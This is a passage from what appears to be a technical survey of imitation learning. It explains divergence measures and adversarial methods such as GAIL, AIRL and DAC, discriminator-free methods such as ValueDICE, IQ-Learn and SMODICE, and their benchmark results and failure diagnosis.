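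The main algorithms assume a finite number of states and a known reward, so they suit cases where the designer knows what the demonstrator values but not how much risk they accept. Lazzati and Metelli extend one of the algorithms to unknown rewards, provided the dynamics are known.

### Measuring the gap

Ghasemipour and colleagues and, independently, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, put most of the common methods into one framework. An *f-divergence* compares two distributions through their density ratio:

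$$D_f(\rho_E,\rho_\pi) = \sum_x \rho_\pi(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\rho_E(x)}{\rho_\pi(x)}\right),$$

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The x can be a state-action pair, a transition or a state. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that a suitable penalty ψ in Ho and Ermon's result makes ψ* equal to any chosen f-divergence.

The *forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* averages log(ρ_E/ρ_π) over the demonstrator's distribution, so it is large if the learner rarely does something that the demonstrator does often. The *reverse KL divergence* averages log(ρ_π/ρ_E) over the learner's distribution, so it is large if the learner often does something that the demonstrator rarely does. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is the sum of two KL divergences, one from each distribution to the equal mixture of the two.

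All of these are zero when the learner matches the demonstrator exactly, so the choice between them affects the best policy only when an exact match is impossible. Suppose a demonstrator driving toward an obstacle goes left, straight into it, or right with probabilities (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). The learner can only choose between policy A, with probabilities (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), and policy B, with (0.94, 0.05, 0.01). In the table, u is the demonstrator's probability divided by the learner's, and the logarithms are natural.

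| Measure | f(u) | Gap for A (50% crashes) | Gap for B (5% crashes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| Reverse KL | −log u | 1.27 | 0.62 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (1+u) log((1+u)/2) | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of u − 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Wasserstein | not an f-divergence | 0.48 | 0.93 |

Minimizing forward KL selects policy A, which drives into the obstacle half the time, because policy B almost never goes right, and this adds 0.49 × log(0.49/0.01), or about 1.91, to B's forward KL. Minimizing reverse KL selects B, because A's frequent crashes add 0.5 × log(0.5/0.02), or about 1.61, to A's reverse KL. Jensen-Shannon divergence is slightly lower for A, and total variation is the same for both.

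The *Wasserstein distance* is the least total distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the table, left, straight on and right are at −1, 0 and 1. Going straight on is then close to both of the demonstrator's usual choices, while nearly half of B's probability has to move all the way from left to right. The ranking depends on the distances the designer assigns. If all three directions are equally far apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation and the policies tie.

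Ke and colleagues found the same pattern in two small tasks by computing the exact divergence for every available policy. The best policy under reverse KL copied one of the demonstrator's two routes, while the best ones under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon blended them. The Jensen-Shannon result depended on how noisy the policies were. Another remedy, besides changing the divergence, is to use a policy that can represent both routes without blending them, such as a diffusion policy.

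Cloning also fits the framework if x is a whole trajectory. A trajectory's probability is the product of the start-state probability, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. The start-state and transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities. Forward KL then compares the policies' actions in the demonstrator's states, which needs only recordings and amounts to cloning with log loss. Reverse KL compares their actions in the learner's states, so it requires knowing how the demonstrator would act there, as in DAgger.

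### Overlap and estimation

In the original ditch example, the learner spends half its discounted time in the ditch, a state that the demonstrator never visits. The forward KL between their state occupancies is about 0.69, but the reverse KL is infinite. The reverse KL stays infinite even if the learner cuts its time in the ditch to 1%, so it does not reflect the improvement. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite, with a maximum of 2 log 2, or about 1.39. It reaches this maximum whenever two distributions do not overlap, however close together they are.

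The Wasserstein distance shrinks steadily as the learner's states approach the demonstrator's, but the designer has to decide how a meter of position compares with a degree of joint angle. *Co-Imitation* (2022), which adjusts a robot's body as well as its behavior, uses this distance to match state distributions. In Ho and Ermon's framework, using the Wasserstein distance corresponds to allowing only cost functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance between states.

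Divergences are also hard to estimate from recordings. Ke and colleagues note that the usual sample-based estimate of an f-divergence is only a lower bound, and that an accurate estimate of reverse KL may need exponentially many samples. A finite set of recordings cannot rule out an infinite reverse KL without further assumptions, because the learner may visit a state that the demonstrator never would. Adding noise to both sets of samples makes them overlap and keeps the divergence finite.

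Matching return distributions raises a similar problem. Lazzati and Metelli prove that matching them in total variation can take exponentially many demonstrations, even if the learner knows the reward and the dynamics. With 11 states and 11 steps, just under 10 billion demonstrations can still leave an average error of at least 0.18. Their methods that use Wasserstein distance instead avoid this exponential growth.

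### How much the choice of divergence matters in practice

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether adversarial imitation beats cloning because it matches states or because it uses a different divergence. They compared cloning with AIRL, an adversarial method that minimizes reverse KL between state-action occupancies, and with their own adversarial method, FAIRL, which minimizes forward KL. The next section covers the reward each method gives the policy. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. With four on Ant, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607.

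The direction of the KL divergence therefore cannot explain most of the advantage over cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues credit state matching, but both adversarial methods also trained by interacting with the environment, while cloning did not. The recordings also kept only every 20th step. Cloning did far better on HalfCheetah in Spencer and colleagues' tests.

These experiments do not show whether reverse KL is safer around obstacles. The demonstrators were policies trained on running and walking tasks, and Ghasemipour and colleagues say that a proper test needs demonstrators with several ways of doing the task. Ke and colleagues' larger experiments have the same limitation, because their demonstrators had only one way of moving. In those experiments, reverse KL reached higher returns than Jensen-Shannon on three of six simulated bodies and similar returns on the other three, but both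 methods needed some of the true reward mixed in to train reliably.

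## Training a policy against a discriminator

Adversarial imitation uses samples to estimate the gap between the two occupancies by training a discriminator D, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. The policy earns a reward that depends on D, so it learns to visit pairs that look like the demonstrator's. Ho and Ermon took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a classifier that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

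### The GAIL loop

GAIL starts with a set of demonstrations and two randomly initialized networks, the policy and the discriminator. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Adjust the discriminator to give higher values to the demonstrator's pairs and lower values to the policy's.
3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward −log(1−D(s,a)).
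4. Adjust the policy to make actions more likely if a high total reward followed them.

The second step increases the usual objective for a two-class classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

Ho and Ermon instead define D as the probability that a pair came from the learner, so D and 1−D are swapped in their formulas. Mixing the two conventions in code would reward the policy for moving away from the demonstrator.

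A single pair contributes ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1−D) to this objective, where ρ_E and ρ_π are the shares that the demonstrator and the learner give it. The slope with respect to D is ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1−D), which is zero at

$$D = \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E+\rho_\pi}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{D}{1-D} = \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}.$$

A fully trained discriminator therefore gives the density ratio between the two occupancies. Substituting it into the objective gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus 2 log 2, the gap that GAIL's cost penalty produces in Ho and Ermon's duality result.

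In the original ditch example, the demonstrator spends all its time on the road and the learner spends about half its time there. The best discriminator has D = 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3 on the road and D = 0 in the ditch. GAIL's reward is then 1.10 per step on the road and zero in the ditch, so the policy earns more reward by drifting less. As the policy improves, D on the road falls toward 1/2, and the discriminator must keep training to stay accurate. Once the learner's occupancy matches the demonstrator's, D is 1/2 for every state-action pair they visit.

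In image generation, the classifier's gradient with respect to the image shows how to change each pixel. In imitation, an action's effects depend on an environment with unknown dynamics, so the policy has to learn from the reward by trial and error instead. Ho and Ermon used *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy's action probabilities can change in one update, which keeps a noisy batch of trials from ruining the policy.

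### From the discriminator's output to a reward

Methods differ in how they turn D into a reward. Suppose a pair makes up 0.2 of the demonstrator's visits and 0.1 of the learner's, so D = 2/3. GAIL's reward is −log(1/3) = 1.10. Another option, log D, gives −0.41. AIRL uses the *log-odds*, log D − log(1−D), which equal the logarithm of the density ratio, or 0.69 here. FAIRL, the forward-KL method, multiplies the log-odds by the density ratio and reverses the sign.

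| Reward | Used by | Learner visits half as often as the demonstrator (D = 2/3) | Equally often (D = 1/2) | Twice as often (D = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | GAIL | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| log D | a GAIL variant | −0.41 | −0.69 | −1.10 |
| log D − log(1−D) | AIRL | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| −(log-odds) × (density ratio) | FAIRL | −1.39 | 0 | 0.35 |

The first three rewards rise with D, so they rank the pairs in the same order. If the discriminator is optimal and all episodes (single runs of the task) have the same length, GAIL's reward corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence and AIRL's to reverse KL. FAIRL's reward seems backwards because it is positive for pairs that the learner visits more often than the demonstrator does. It encourages the policy to spread out beyond the demonstrator's behavior and then close in on it. The reward is negative for pairs that the demonstrator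 visits more often, and the penalty grows quickly. A pair that the demonstrator visits 20 times as often as the learner earns about −60.

### Rewards that favor long or short episodes

An episode often ends early, for example when a walking robot falls or an arm touches its target, and reinforcement learning programs usually count all later reward as zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this convention biases adversarial imitation. GAIL's reward is always positive, so the agent loses reward whenever an episode ends early. If the reward is log D, every step's reward is negative, so the agent can gain by ending the episode early. The log-odds can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the learner's pairs and gives them negative rewards, such as −2.2 at D = 0.1. The agent may then learn to end its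 episodes early before it learns anything about the task.

Their example has two states and a goal. The demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, but the learner can also go back from state 2 to state 1. Suppose the learner already matches the demonstrator, so D is 1/2 for both of the demonstrator's moves and each earns 0.69 under GAIL's reward. At a discount of 0.99, going straight to the goal has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 0.69, or about 1.38. Going back once before finishing has a return of at least 0.69 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 0.69, or about 2.05, even if the backward move earns nothing. A policy that already matches the demonstrator can therefore raise its return by going back.

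Kostrikov and colleagues measured the bias on Hopper, a one-legged hopping task in which staying upright earns reward. They fixed D at 1/2 for every pair, so the agent received a constant reward per step and no information about the demonstrator. The agent still reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the demonstrator's, and outperformed cloning. The same constant-reward control would help in any evaluation where good behavior also makes episodes longer.

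Their method, DAC, corrects the bias by treating the end of an episode as a move into an *absorbing state*, which the agent can never leave. DAC adds this state, marked by an extra input, to both the demonstrations and the agent's trials. The discriminator estimates D for the absorbing state as for any other, and the agent keeps earning the resulting reward after the episode ends.

In the two-state example, a learner that matches the demonstrator now earns 0.69 at every step, before and after reaching the goal, for a total return of 0.69/(1−0.99), or about 69. Looping no longer helps, because it replaces one of these steps with a backward move that the demonstrator never makes. The fix also works with log D and the log-odds as rewards. On Hopper, a demonstrator that rarely falls rarely enters the absorbing state. If the learner falls often, D is low in that state, so falling no longer lets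 the learner escape a negative reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested DAC on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. Given 600 human demonstrations, DAC quickly learned to imitate them, while training with GAIL's reward and no absorbing state failed completely.

DAC also needs about 10 times fewer trials than GAIL on average. GAIL's reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning that each update uses fresh trials from the current policy, and GAIL needed up to 25 million steps on some tasks. DAC needs fewer trials because it is *off-policy*, meaning that it stores past steps in a *replay buffer* and reuses them to train the policy and the discriminator.

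The saving has a theoretical drawback, because the discriminator now compares the demonstrator with a mixture of all past policies. Reweighting the stored steps would correct this, but the weights are hard to estimate, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that DAC worked well without them. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) also attributes GAIL's need for trials to its on-policy learner and proposes an off-policy replacement. It further suggests that the value function, which predicts future reward, might be trained directly on the demonstrations, without a separate discriminator.

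### The first benchmarks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to running with a humanoid body that has 376 inputs and 17 action dimensions. The demonstrators were policies trained with TRPO on the true rewards. On the larger tasks other than Reacher, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, however many demonstration trajectories GAIL was given. The table gives some of the average returns.

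| Task | Trajectories | Cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL matched the demonstrator on Humanoid at every dataset size, while cloning stayed below 60% of the demonstrator's performance, but GAIL took 75 million steps of practice. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, cloning did better than GAIL with both 4 and 18 trajectories. With 4 trajectories, GAIL averaged below the −43.2 that random actions scored. Adding a small reward for entropy raised its average to −32.4, still far below cloning's average.

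Ho and Ermon kept only one step in 20 from each trajectory, leaving about 50 pairs, which makes the tasks harder for cloning. Kostrikov and colleagues used the same setup and noted that cloning is competitive with GAIL on full trajectories. The benchmark therefore shows that GAIL can learn from very few pairs, but not that it beats cloning on full trajectories. Spencer and colleagues' results with better-trained clones are another reason to doubt that it does.

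### AIRL and rewards that outlast training

GAIL's discriminator is of little use as a reward once training succeeds, because D is then about 1/2 everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to produce a reward that can train new policies later. They gave the discriminator the form

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad \log D - \log(1-D) = f - \log\pi(a\mid s).$$

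π(a|s) is already known, so f is the only part of the discriminator D that needs training. When the policy matches the demonstrator perfectly, D is 1/2, but f equals log π_E(a|s), which is still higher for the actions the demonstrator prefers.

This f can fail in a new environment because it also reflects the old dynamics. Suppose the demonstrator always goes left around a wall. A reward for turning left reproduces this behavior, but it is wrong if someone moves the wall so that only the right side is open. AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

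$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Over an infinite run, the discounted h terms cancel except for −h at the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The h terms can therefore guide the agent from step to step without changing which policy is best, and this leaves g to represent the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

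"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests the learned reward g by changing the environment and training a new policy on g. In a maze with a moved wall, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. In a second test, with two of Ant's legs shrunk and disabled, a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's original policy. AIRL had an advantage over GAIL because its new policy was trained with the altered body, but GAIL had no usable reward for retraining.

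When the environment stayed the same, the two methods performed about equally well. With 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,840 on HalfCheetah and GAIL scored 1,643, while on Ant AIRL scored 1,239 and GAIL scored 1,359. Restricting AIRL's reward to states lowered its HalfCheetah score to 892, so the restriction makes sense mainly when someone plans to reuse the reward.

### A comparison of half a million agents

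By 2021, researchers had proposed many changes to GAIL, usually tested a few at a time. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Each task paired an environment with demonstrations from either a trained policy or a person. In some environments the agent walked or ran, and in others it controlled a simulated hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail.

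They chose settings at random for each agent and scored it by its average return throughout training, which favors fast learners. For each option, such as a particular reward function, they mainly reported the 95th percentile score among agents that used it. This estimates how well the option does after a moderate amount of tuning. However, the scores used the true reward, which people who turn to imitation often lack, so those people may find it harder to identify good settings.

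AIRL's reward was the best for demonstrations from trained policies, and GAIL's was the best for human demonstrations. FAIRL's reward did much worse, probably because of its very large penalties. Absorbing states were essential when episodes varied in length. Without them, GAIL's reward appeared much better than the others on tasks that favored longer survival, but adding them removed this advantage.

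*Observation normalization*, which rescales each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, often changed performance more than switching the reward or the reinforcement learning algorithm did. It helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so it needs testing on each new task. Three off-policy algorithms performed about equally well, and all needed far fewer trials than PPO, a close relative of TRPO.

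Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning. Orsini and colleagues found little benefit, because the untrained discriminator and value network usually degraded the policy before they became useful.

The best discriminators had a single hidden layer. *Regularization* (measures that limit overfitting) was unnecessary on the four easiest tasks but mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks. *Spectral normalization*, which limits how sharply the output can change with the input, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques from supervised learning, were only slightly worse and about as good as the gradient penalty that DAC uses. Without a regularizer inside the network, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

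Human demonstrations changed several of these results. Smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularization worked better, and it was often better to hide the actions from the discriminator. The learner may have been unable to match the human data exactly, because people may pause to think and had decided for themselves when the task was finished, while every learner's episode lasted exactly 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's reward did better because the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite when a mismatch is unavoidable, while reverse KL can be infinite. These findings come from only two tasks, and some of the hammering demonstrations were probably failures, but the findings are a good reason not to choose a method for human data based on synthetic demonstrations alone.

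People may also do the same task in several styles. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, lists difficulty with this variation among GAIL's main limitations and describes InfoGAIL as one response. InfoGAIL gives the policy, but not the discriminator, an extra input that selects a style.

### Searching for a reward function automatically

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a program to search for new reward functions, starting with the four in the table above. In each round, a language model received the code and scores of two reward functions and wrote new ones that combined them. The program trained a policy with each candidate and kept the candidates whose policies came closest to the demonstrations in Wasserstein distance, which can be computed without the true reward. It tested 200 candidates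 in three hours on a simplified version of Space Invaders.

The best candidate, which they named DAIL, uses the log-odds x:

$$r(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,[\tanh(x)+1] = D\cdot\frac{D^2}{D^2+(1-D)^2}.$$

DAIL's reward is 0.53, 0.25 and 0.07 for the three columns of the earlier table. It always lies between 0 and 1 and falls quickly for pairs that the learner visits too often. Chirra and colleagues found that log-odds near −2 were typical of almost random behavior. At −2, GAIL's reward is 0.13, or 18% of its value at an even match, while DAIL's is 0.002, or less than 1%. Chirra and colleagues think this steeper drop filters out poor behavior and makes learning more stable. The formula's two factors performed worse when used separately, which supports this explanation.

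On Space Invaders, DAIL's policies were 20% closer to the demonstrations than GAIL's, and their returns, scaled between a random policy and the demonstrator, were 12.5% higher. DAIL also clearly beat all four older rewards on Asterix and Breakout, two other simplified arcade games. On five simulated bodies, including Ant and Hopper, it had the highest mean score, though its median was slightly below AIRL's.

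DAIL's advantage over GAIL depended on how the discriminator was regularized. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, DAIL averaged 0.80 over the three games with spectral normalization, while GAIL averaged 0.32. Without regularization, GAIL was slightly ahead, at 0.85 to 0.80. DAIL scored higher under three of the five settings, so it is worth testing alongside GAIL's reward but isn't a safe replacement in every program.

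DAIL's reward is always positive, so like GAIL's, it should encourage the agent to prolong episodes. Episodes in the games varied in length, and Chirra and colleagues suspect that AIRL did badly there because its mostly negative rewards encouraged the agent to end episodes early. The sign of DAIL's reward may explain part of its lead over AIRL in the games, but not its lead over GAIL. On tasks the agent should finish quickly, DAIL would probably need absorbing states too.

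DAIL doesn't minimize any known f-divergence, so no theorem guarantees that its policy will approach the demonstrator's. All of the demonstrations came from trained policies. Given Orsini and colleagues' findings, how well DAIL performs with human demonstrations is an open question.

### Diagnosing a failed run

A low return does not show whether the fault lies in the policy's training, the discriminator or the reward. The table lists four common faults that developers can tell apart.

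| Fault | Symptom | Remedies to try |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable training | Returns rise and then collapse, or vary widely between repeated runs | A lower discriminator learning rate, regularization, a bounded reward |
| Overfitted discriminator | D is high on the demonstrations used in training but low on new ones | A smaller network, dropout or weight decay, randomly altered copies of images, more demonstrations |
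| Irrelevant visual features | The discriminator recognizes the demonstrator from opening frames, before anyone has acted | A penalty for telling those frames apart, the same starting positions for both |
| Biased reward | The agent stalls or ends episodes early, and fixing D at 1/2 gives similar behavior | Absorbing states |

Training can become unstable when the discriminator is too accurate. If it gives D = 0.001 to one of the learner's pairs and 0.002 to a better one, GAIL's rewards differ by only 0.001, which gives the policy very little guidance on what to improve. Log-odds rewards differ by 0.69, but both are below −6, so the policy again has an incentive to end the episode. Training the discriminator more slowly gives the policy more time to improve before its pairs become easy to distinguish from the expert's.

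GAIL training can be stable and still produce a poor policy. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tested GAIL on a tabletop game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. Several measures kept training stable, including freezing the discriminator based on its accuracy on the agent's samples. The discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%, but the resulting policy played poorly. Accuracy near 50% can mean that the policy matches the demonstrator, or that the discriminator is missing an important difference.

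The researchers then varied the distance between the peg and the ball and found that D fell steadily as the distance grew. The discriminator had correctly associated staying close to the ball with the demonstrator. They suggest using such findings to help design a reward by hand. They caution that the discriminator may also have relied on the size of the actions, so the test does not explain why play was poor.

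Images make overfitting worse because they contain many details irrelevant to the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images and other sensor readings, using 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks had started in all 100 demonstrations. When the researchers tested a version of GAIL on 25 new demonstrations, D was close to 1 for the training demonstrations but below 1/2 for the new ones, which means the discriminator classified new recordings of the demonstrator as the learner's.

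Performance improved a great deal when the learner's trials started from block positions in the demonstrations, which confirmed that the discriminator had been using those positions to identify the demonstrator. The problem can also get worse as the policy improves. Once the policy lifts the block as the demonstrator does, only irrelevant details distinguish the two, so a successful policy can lose its reward.

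Ordinary regularization does not solve this, because the discriminator needs the block positions to judge whether the arm is lifting the right block. TRAIL, a method from Żołna and colleagues, uses the first 10 frames of each episode, when neither the demonstrator nor the learner has done much, so any difference between their frames should be irrelevant to the task. If the discriminator can tell the demonstrator's early frames from the learner's better than chance, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on those frames, so the discriminator gradually stops using the differences. TRAIL also ends an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed high for several steps. This keeps successful behavior rare in the learner's data, so it remains useful for recognizing the demonstrator.

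With the two extra blocks present, TRAIL scored about 180 out of 200, while GAIL with the same early stopping scored about 30. Both methods used *data augmentation*, which randomly changes the color, cropping and rotation of the images. Without it, TRAIL's score fell to about 10, so the opening-frame penalty was not enough by itself. TRAIL also learned to lift the block when the gripper in the demonstrations had a different color from the learner's.

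TRAIL relies on the designer to find data that contain irrelevant differences but no task behavior. Opening frames are a poor choice if the demonstrator starts the task immediately or if the distracting details appear only later. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) proposes a more general penalty, intended to make the discriminator rely on features that also identify the demonstrator outside the training data.

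## Matching without a discriminator or without new trials

Adversarial imitation needs trials with the current policy, and its reward keeps changing as the discriminator trains. Each method in the table avoids at least one of these problems.

| Method | Recordings it needs | New trials | What trains in alternation with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueDICE | Demonstrations with actions | Optional | A value function |
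| IQ-Learn | Demonstrations with actions | Optional | Nothing if actions are discrete, otherwise a value function |
| SMODICE | States from demonstrations, plus other recordings with actions | None | Nothing |
| PWIL | Demonstrations, usually with actions | Required | Nothing beyond ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Neural Density Imitation | Demonstrations with actions | Required | Nothing beyond ordinary reinforcement learning |

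### Removing the learner's samples from the objective

DAC saves trials by reusing old ones, but it then compares the demonstrator with a mixture of past policies. ValueDICE, a method from Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, keeps the comparison with the current policy and removes the need to sample from it. It starts from a known formula for reverse KL:

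$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E) = \min_x\; \log \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[e^{x(s,a)}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[x(s,a)\big].$$

The best x is log(ρ_π/ρ_E), up to a constant. The demonstrations supply the first average, but the second still requires trials with the current policy. ValueDICE therefore replaces x with the difference between two values of a new function ν:

$$x(s,a) = \nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s',a')\big],$$

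where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy would take there. When we average x over the learner's occupancy, each step subtracts the discounted ν that the following step adds. Everything cancels except the first term, (1−γ)E[ν(s₀,a₀)], which depends only on where episodes start and what the policy does there.

The original ditch example confirms this. Let ν be 1 on the road and 0 in the ditch. Then x is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199 on the road and 0 in the ditch. The learner spends 0.01/0.0199 of its time on the road, so the average of x is 0.01. The shortcut gives the same 0.01, as (1−γ) × 1, without using the learner's share of time on the road.

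ValueDICE trains ν to minimize the resulting objective and the policy to maximize it. The function ν acts as a value function for the reward log(ρ_π/ρ_E), so the policy learns to choose actions with low ν. ValueDICE therefore needs no discriminator, explicit reward or separate reinforcement learning step. But training can still be unstable because the two networks optimize the same objective in opposite directions.

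With a single demonstration trajectory, ValueDICE did at least as well as DAC on every simulated body tested except Walker2d. It also beat cloning when neither method could run new trials. With ten trajectories, cloning matched the demonstrator too. Rajaraman and colleagues' limit on learning from recordings alone concerns the worst case, so these benchmark results do not contradict it.

Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* that small batches give biased gradients, because the objective takes the logarithm of an average. For example, if e^x is 1 for half the samples and 9 for the rest, the correct value is log 5, or 1.61. Batches of one sample give either log 1, which is 0, or log 9, which is 2.20, and these average 1.10. Kostrikov and colleagues knew about the bias but found it made little difference in their tests.

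The two groups also disagree about ValueDICE's use of stored trials. ValueDICE mixes these trials into both distributions, at a weight of 10%, to train ν on experience outside the demonstrations. Sun and colleagues object that this changes the matching problem, while Kostrikov and colleagues show that an exact copy of the demonstrator is still the best solution. Both are right. If the learner cannot copy the demonstrator exactly, the mixture can change which imperfect policy is best.

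Sun and colleagues' third objection, in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021), is that the change of variables assumes samples come strictly from a stationary state-action distribution, which is rarely true in training. They tested ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with demonstrations from policies trained by different algorithms. Its results depended on the source of the demonstrations, and it sometimes failed to learn the demonstrator's policy, so it is worth testing ValueDICE on several sets of demonstrations.

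### One value function for the reward and the policy

If the actions are discrete, the second network is unnecessary. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train only a *soft Q-function*, Q(s,a), which predicts future reward plus a bonus for future randomness. It determines the policy, the value V of each state and the reward:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

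Suppose Q is 2 for turning left and 0 for turning right. The policy turns left 88% of the time, and V is 2.13. If both actions lead to states where V is also 2.13, and γ is 0.9, the implied rewards are 0.09 for left and −1.91 for right.

IQ-Learn then looks for the Q that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\phi(r(s,a))\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

The first term rewards the demonstrator's actions, and the second stops Q from rising everywhere. The second term comes from the same cancellation as in ValueDICE, so it requires only starting states. The function φ and any limits on r determine how the gap is measured. Limiting the size of the reward gives total variation, limiting how quickly it changes gives the Wasserstein distance, and penalizing its square gives the χ² divergence, another f-divergence.

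Garg and colleagues prove that this objective is concave in Q, so any local maximum is a global maximum. The guarantee applies to the values of Q, not to the weights of a neural network that represents them. With continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy network and again alternates between updating Q and updating the policy.

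The method needs demonstrations that include actions and next states, and it can also use new trials. Garg and colleagues report scores 3 to 7 times those of earlier methods on Atari games, with a third as many trials. But if the same action can lead to different next states, using one recorded next state in place of the average biases the estimate whenever φ is curved. Without new trials, the network can only extrapolate the values of Q in unfamiliar states.

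### Adding recordings of other behavior

Recordings of other behavior can show where unfamiliar actions lead, even if the person or agent recorded was bad at the task. SMODICE, which Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022) present in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, combines such recordings with demonstrations that contain only states. Burnwal and colleagues note that offline learning from state-only demonstrations needs extra data from the imitator that includes both states and actions.

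Let ρ_O be the occupancy of these other recordings. SMODICE minimizes an upper bound on the reverse KL between the state occupancies:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s)\,\|\,\rho_E(s)\big) \le \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\rho_O(s)}{\rho_E(s)}\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_O(s,a)\big).$$

The first term favors states that the demonstrator visits more often than the other recordings do. The second keeps the policy close to actions that someone has recorded. Training has three steps:

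1. Train a discriminator once to separate the demonstrator's states from those in the other recordings. Its log-odds give a fixed reward, R(s) = log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_O(s)).
2. Train a value function V on the other recordings. V(s) is the Lagrange multiplier for the Bellman flow constraint at state s, so it accounts for where each action leads.
3. Use R(s) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s) to calculate a weight for each recorded action, then clone the actions with those weights.

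The weight estimates ρ\*(s,a)/ρ_O(s,a), where ρ\* is the occupancy that optimizes the bound. An action gets a high weight if it leads toward the demonstrator's states, even if it came from a poor run. Each step finishes before the next begins, so training doesn't alternate between updating the policy and updating the reward.

On Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, SMODICE came close to the demonstrator's performance when given one demonstration trajectory without actions. The other recordings contained about a million random transitions and up to 200 good trajectories, so the experiment mainly tested whether SMODICE could find good behavior among bad. SMODICE was also the only method in the comparison to make progress on HalfCheetah when the demonstrator's torso was half as long as the learner's. Sikchi and colleagues later used it as a baseline for RLZero.

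SMODICE can learn from examples of success instead of complete demonstrations. Ma and colleagues treat these examples as the states of an imaginary demonstrator who can teleport straight to the goal. With this approach, SMODICE was the only method tested that learned to operate a simulated microwave.

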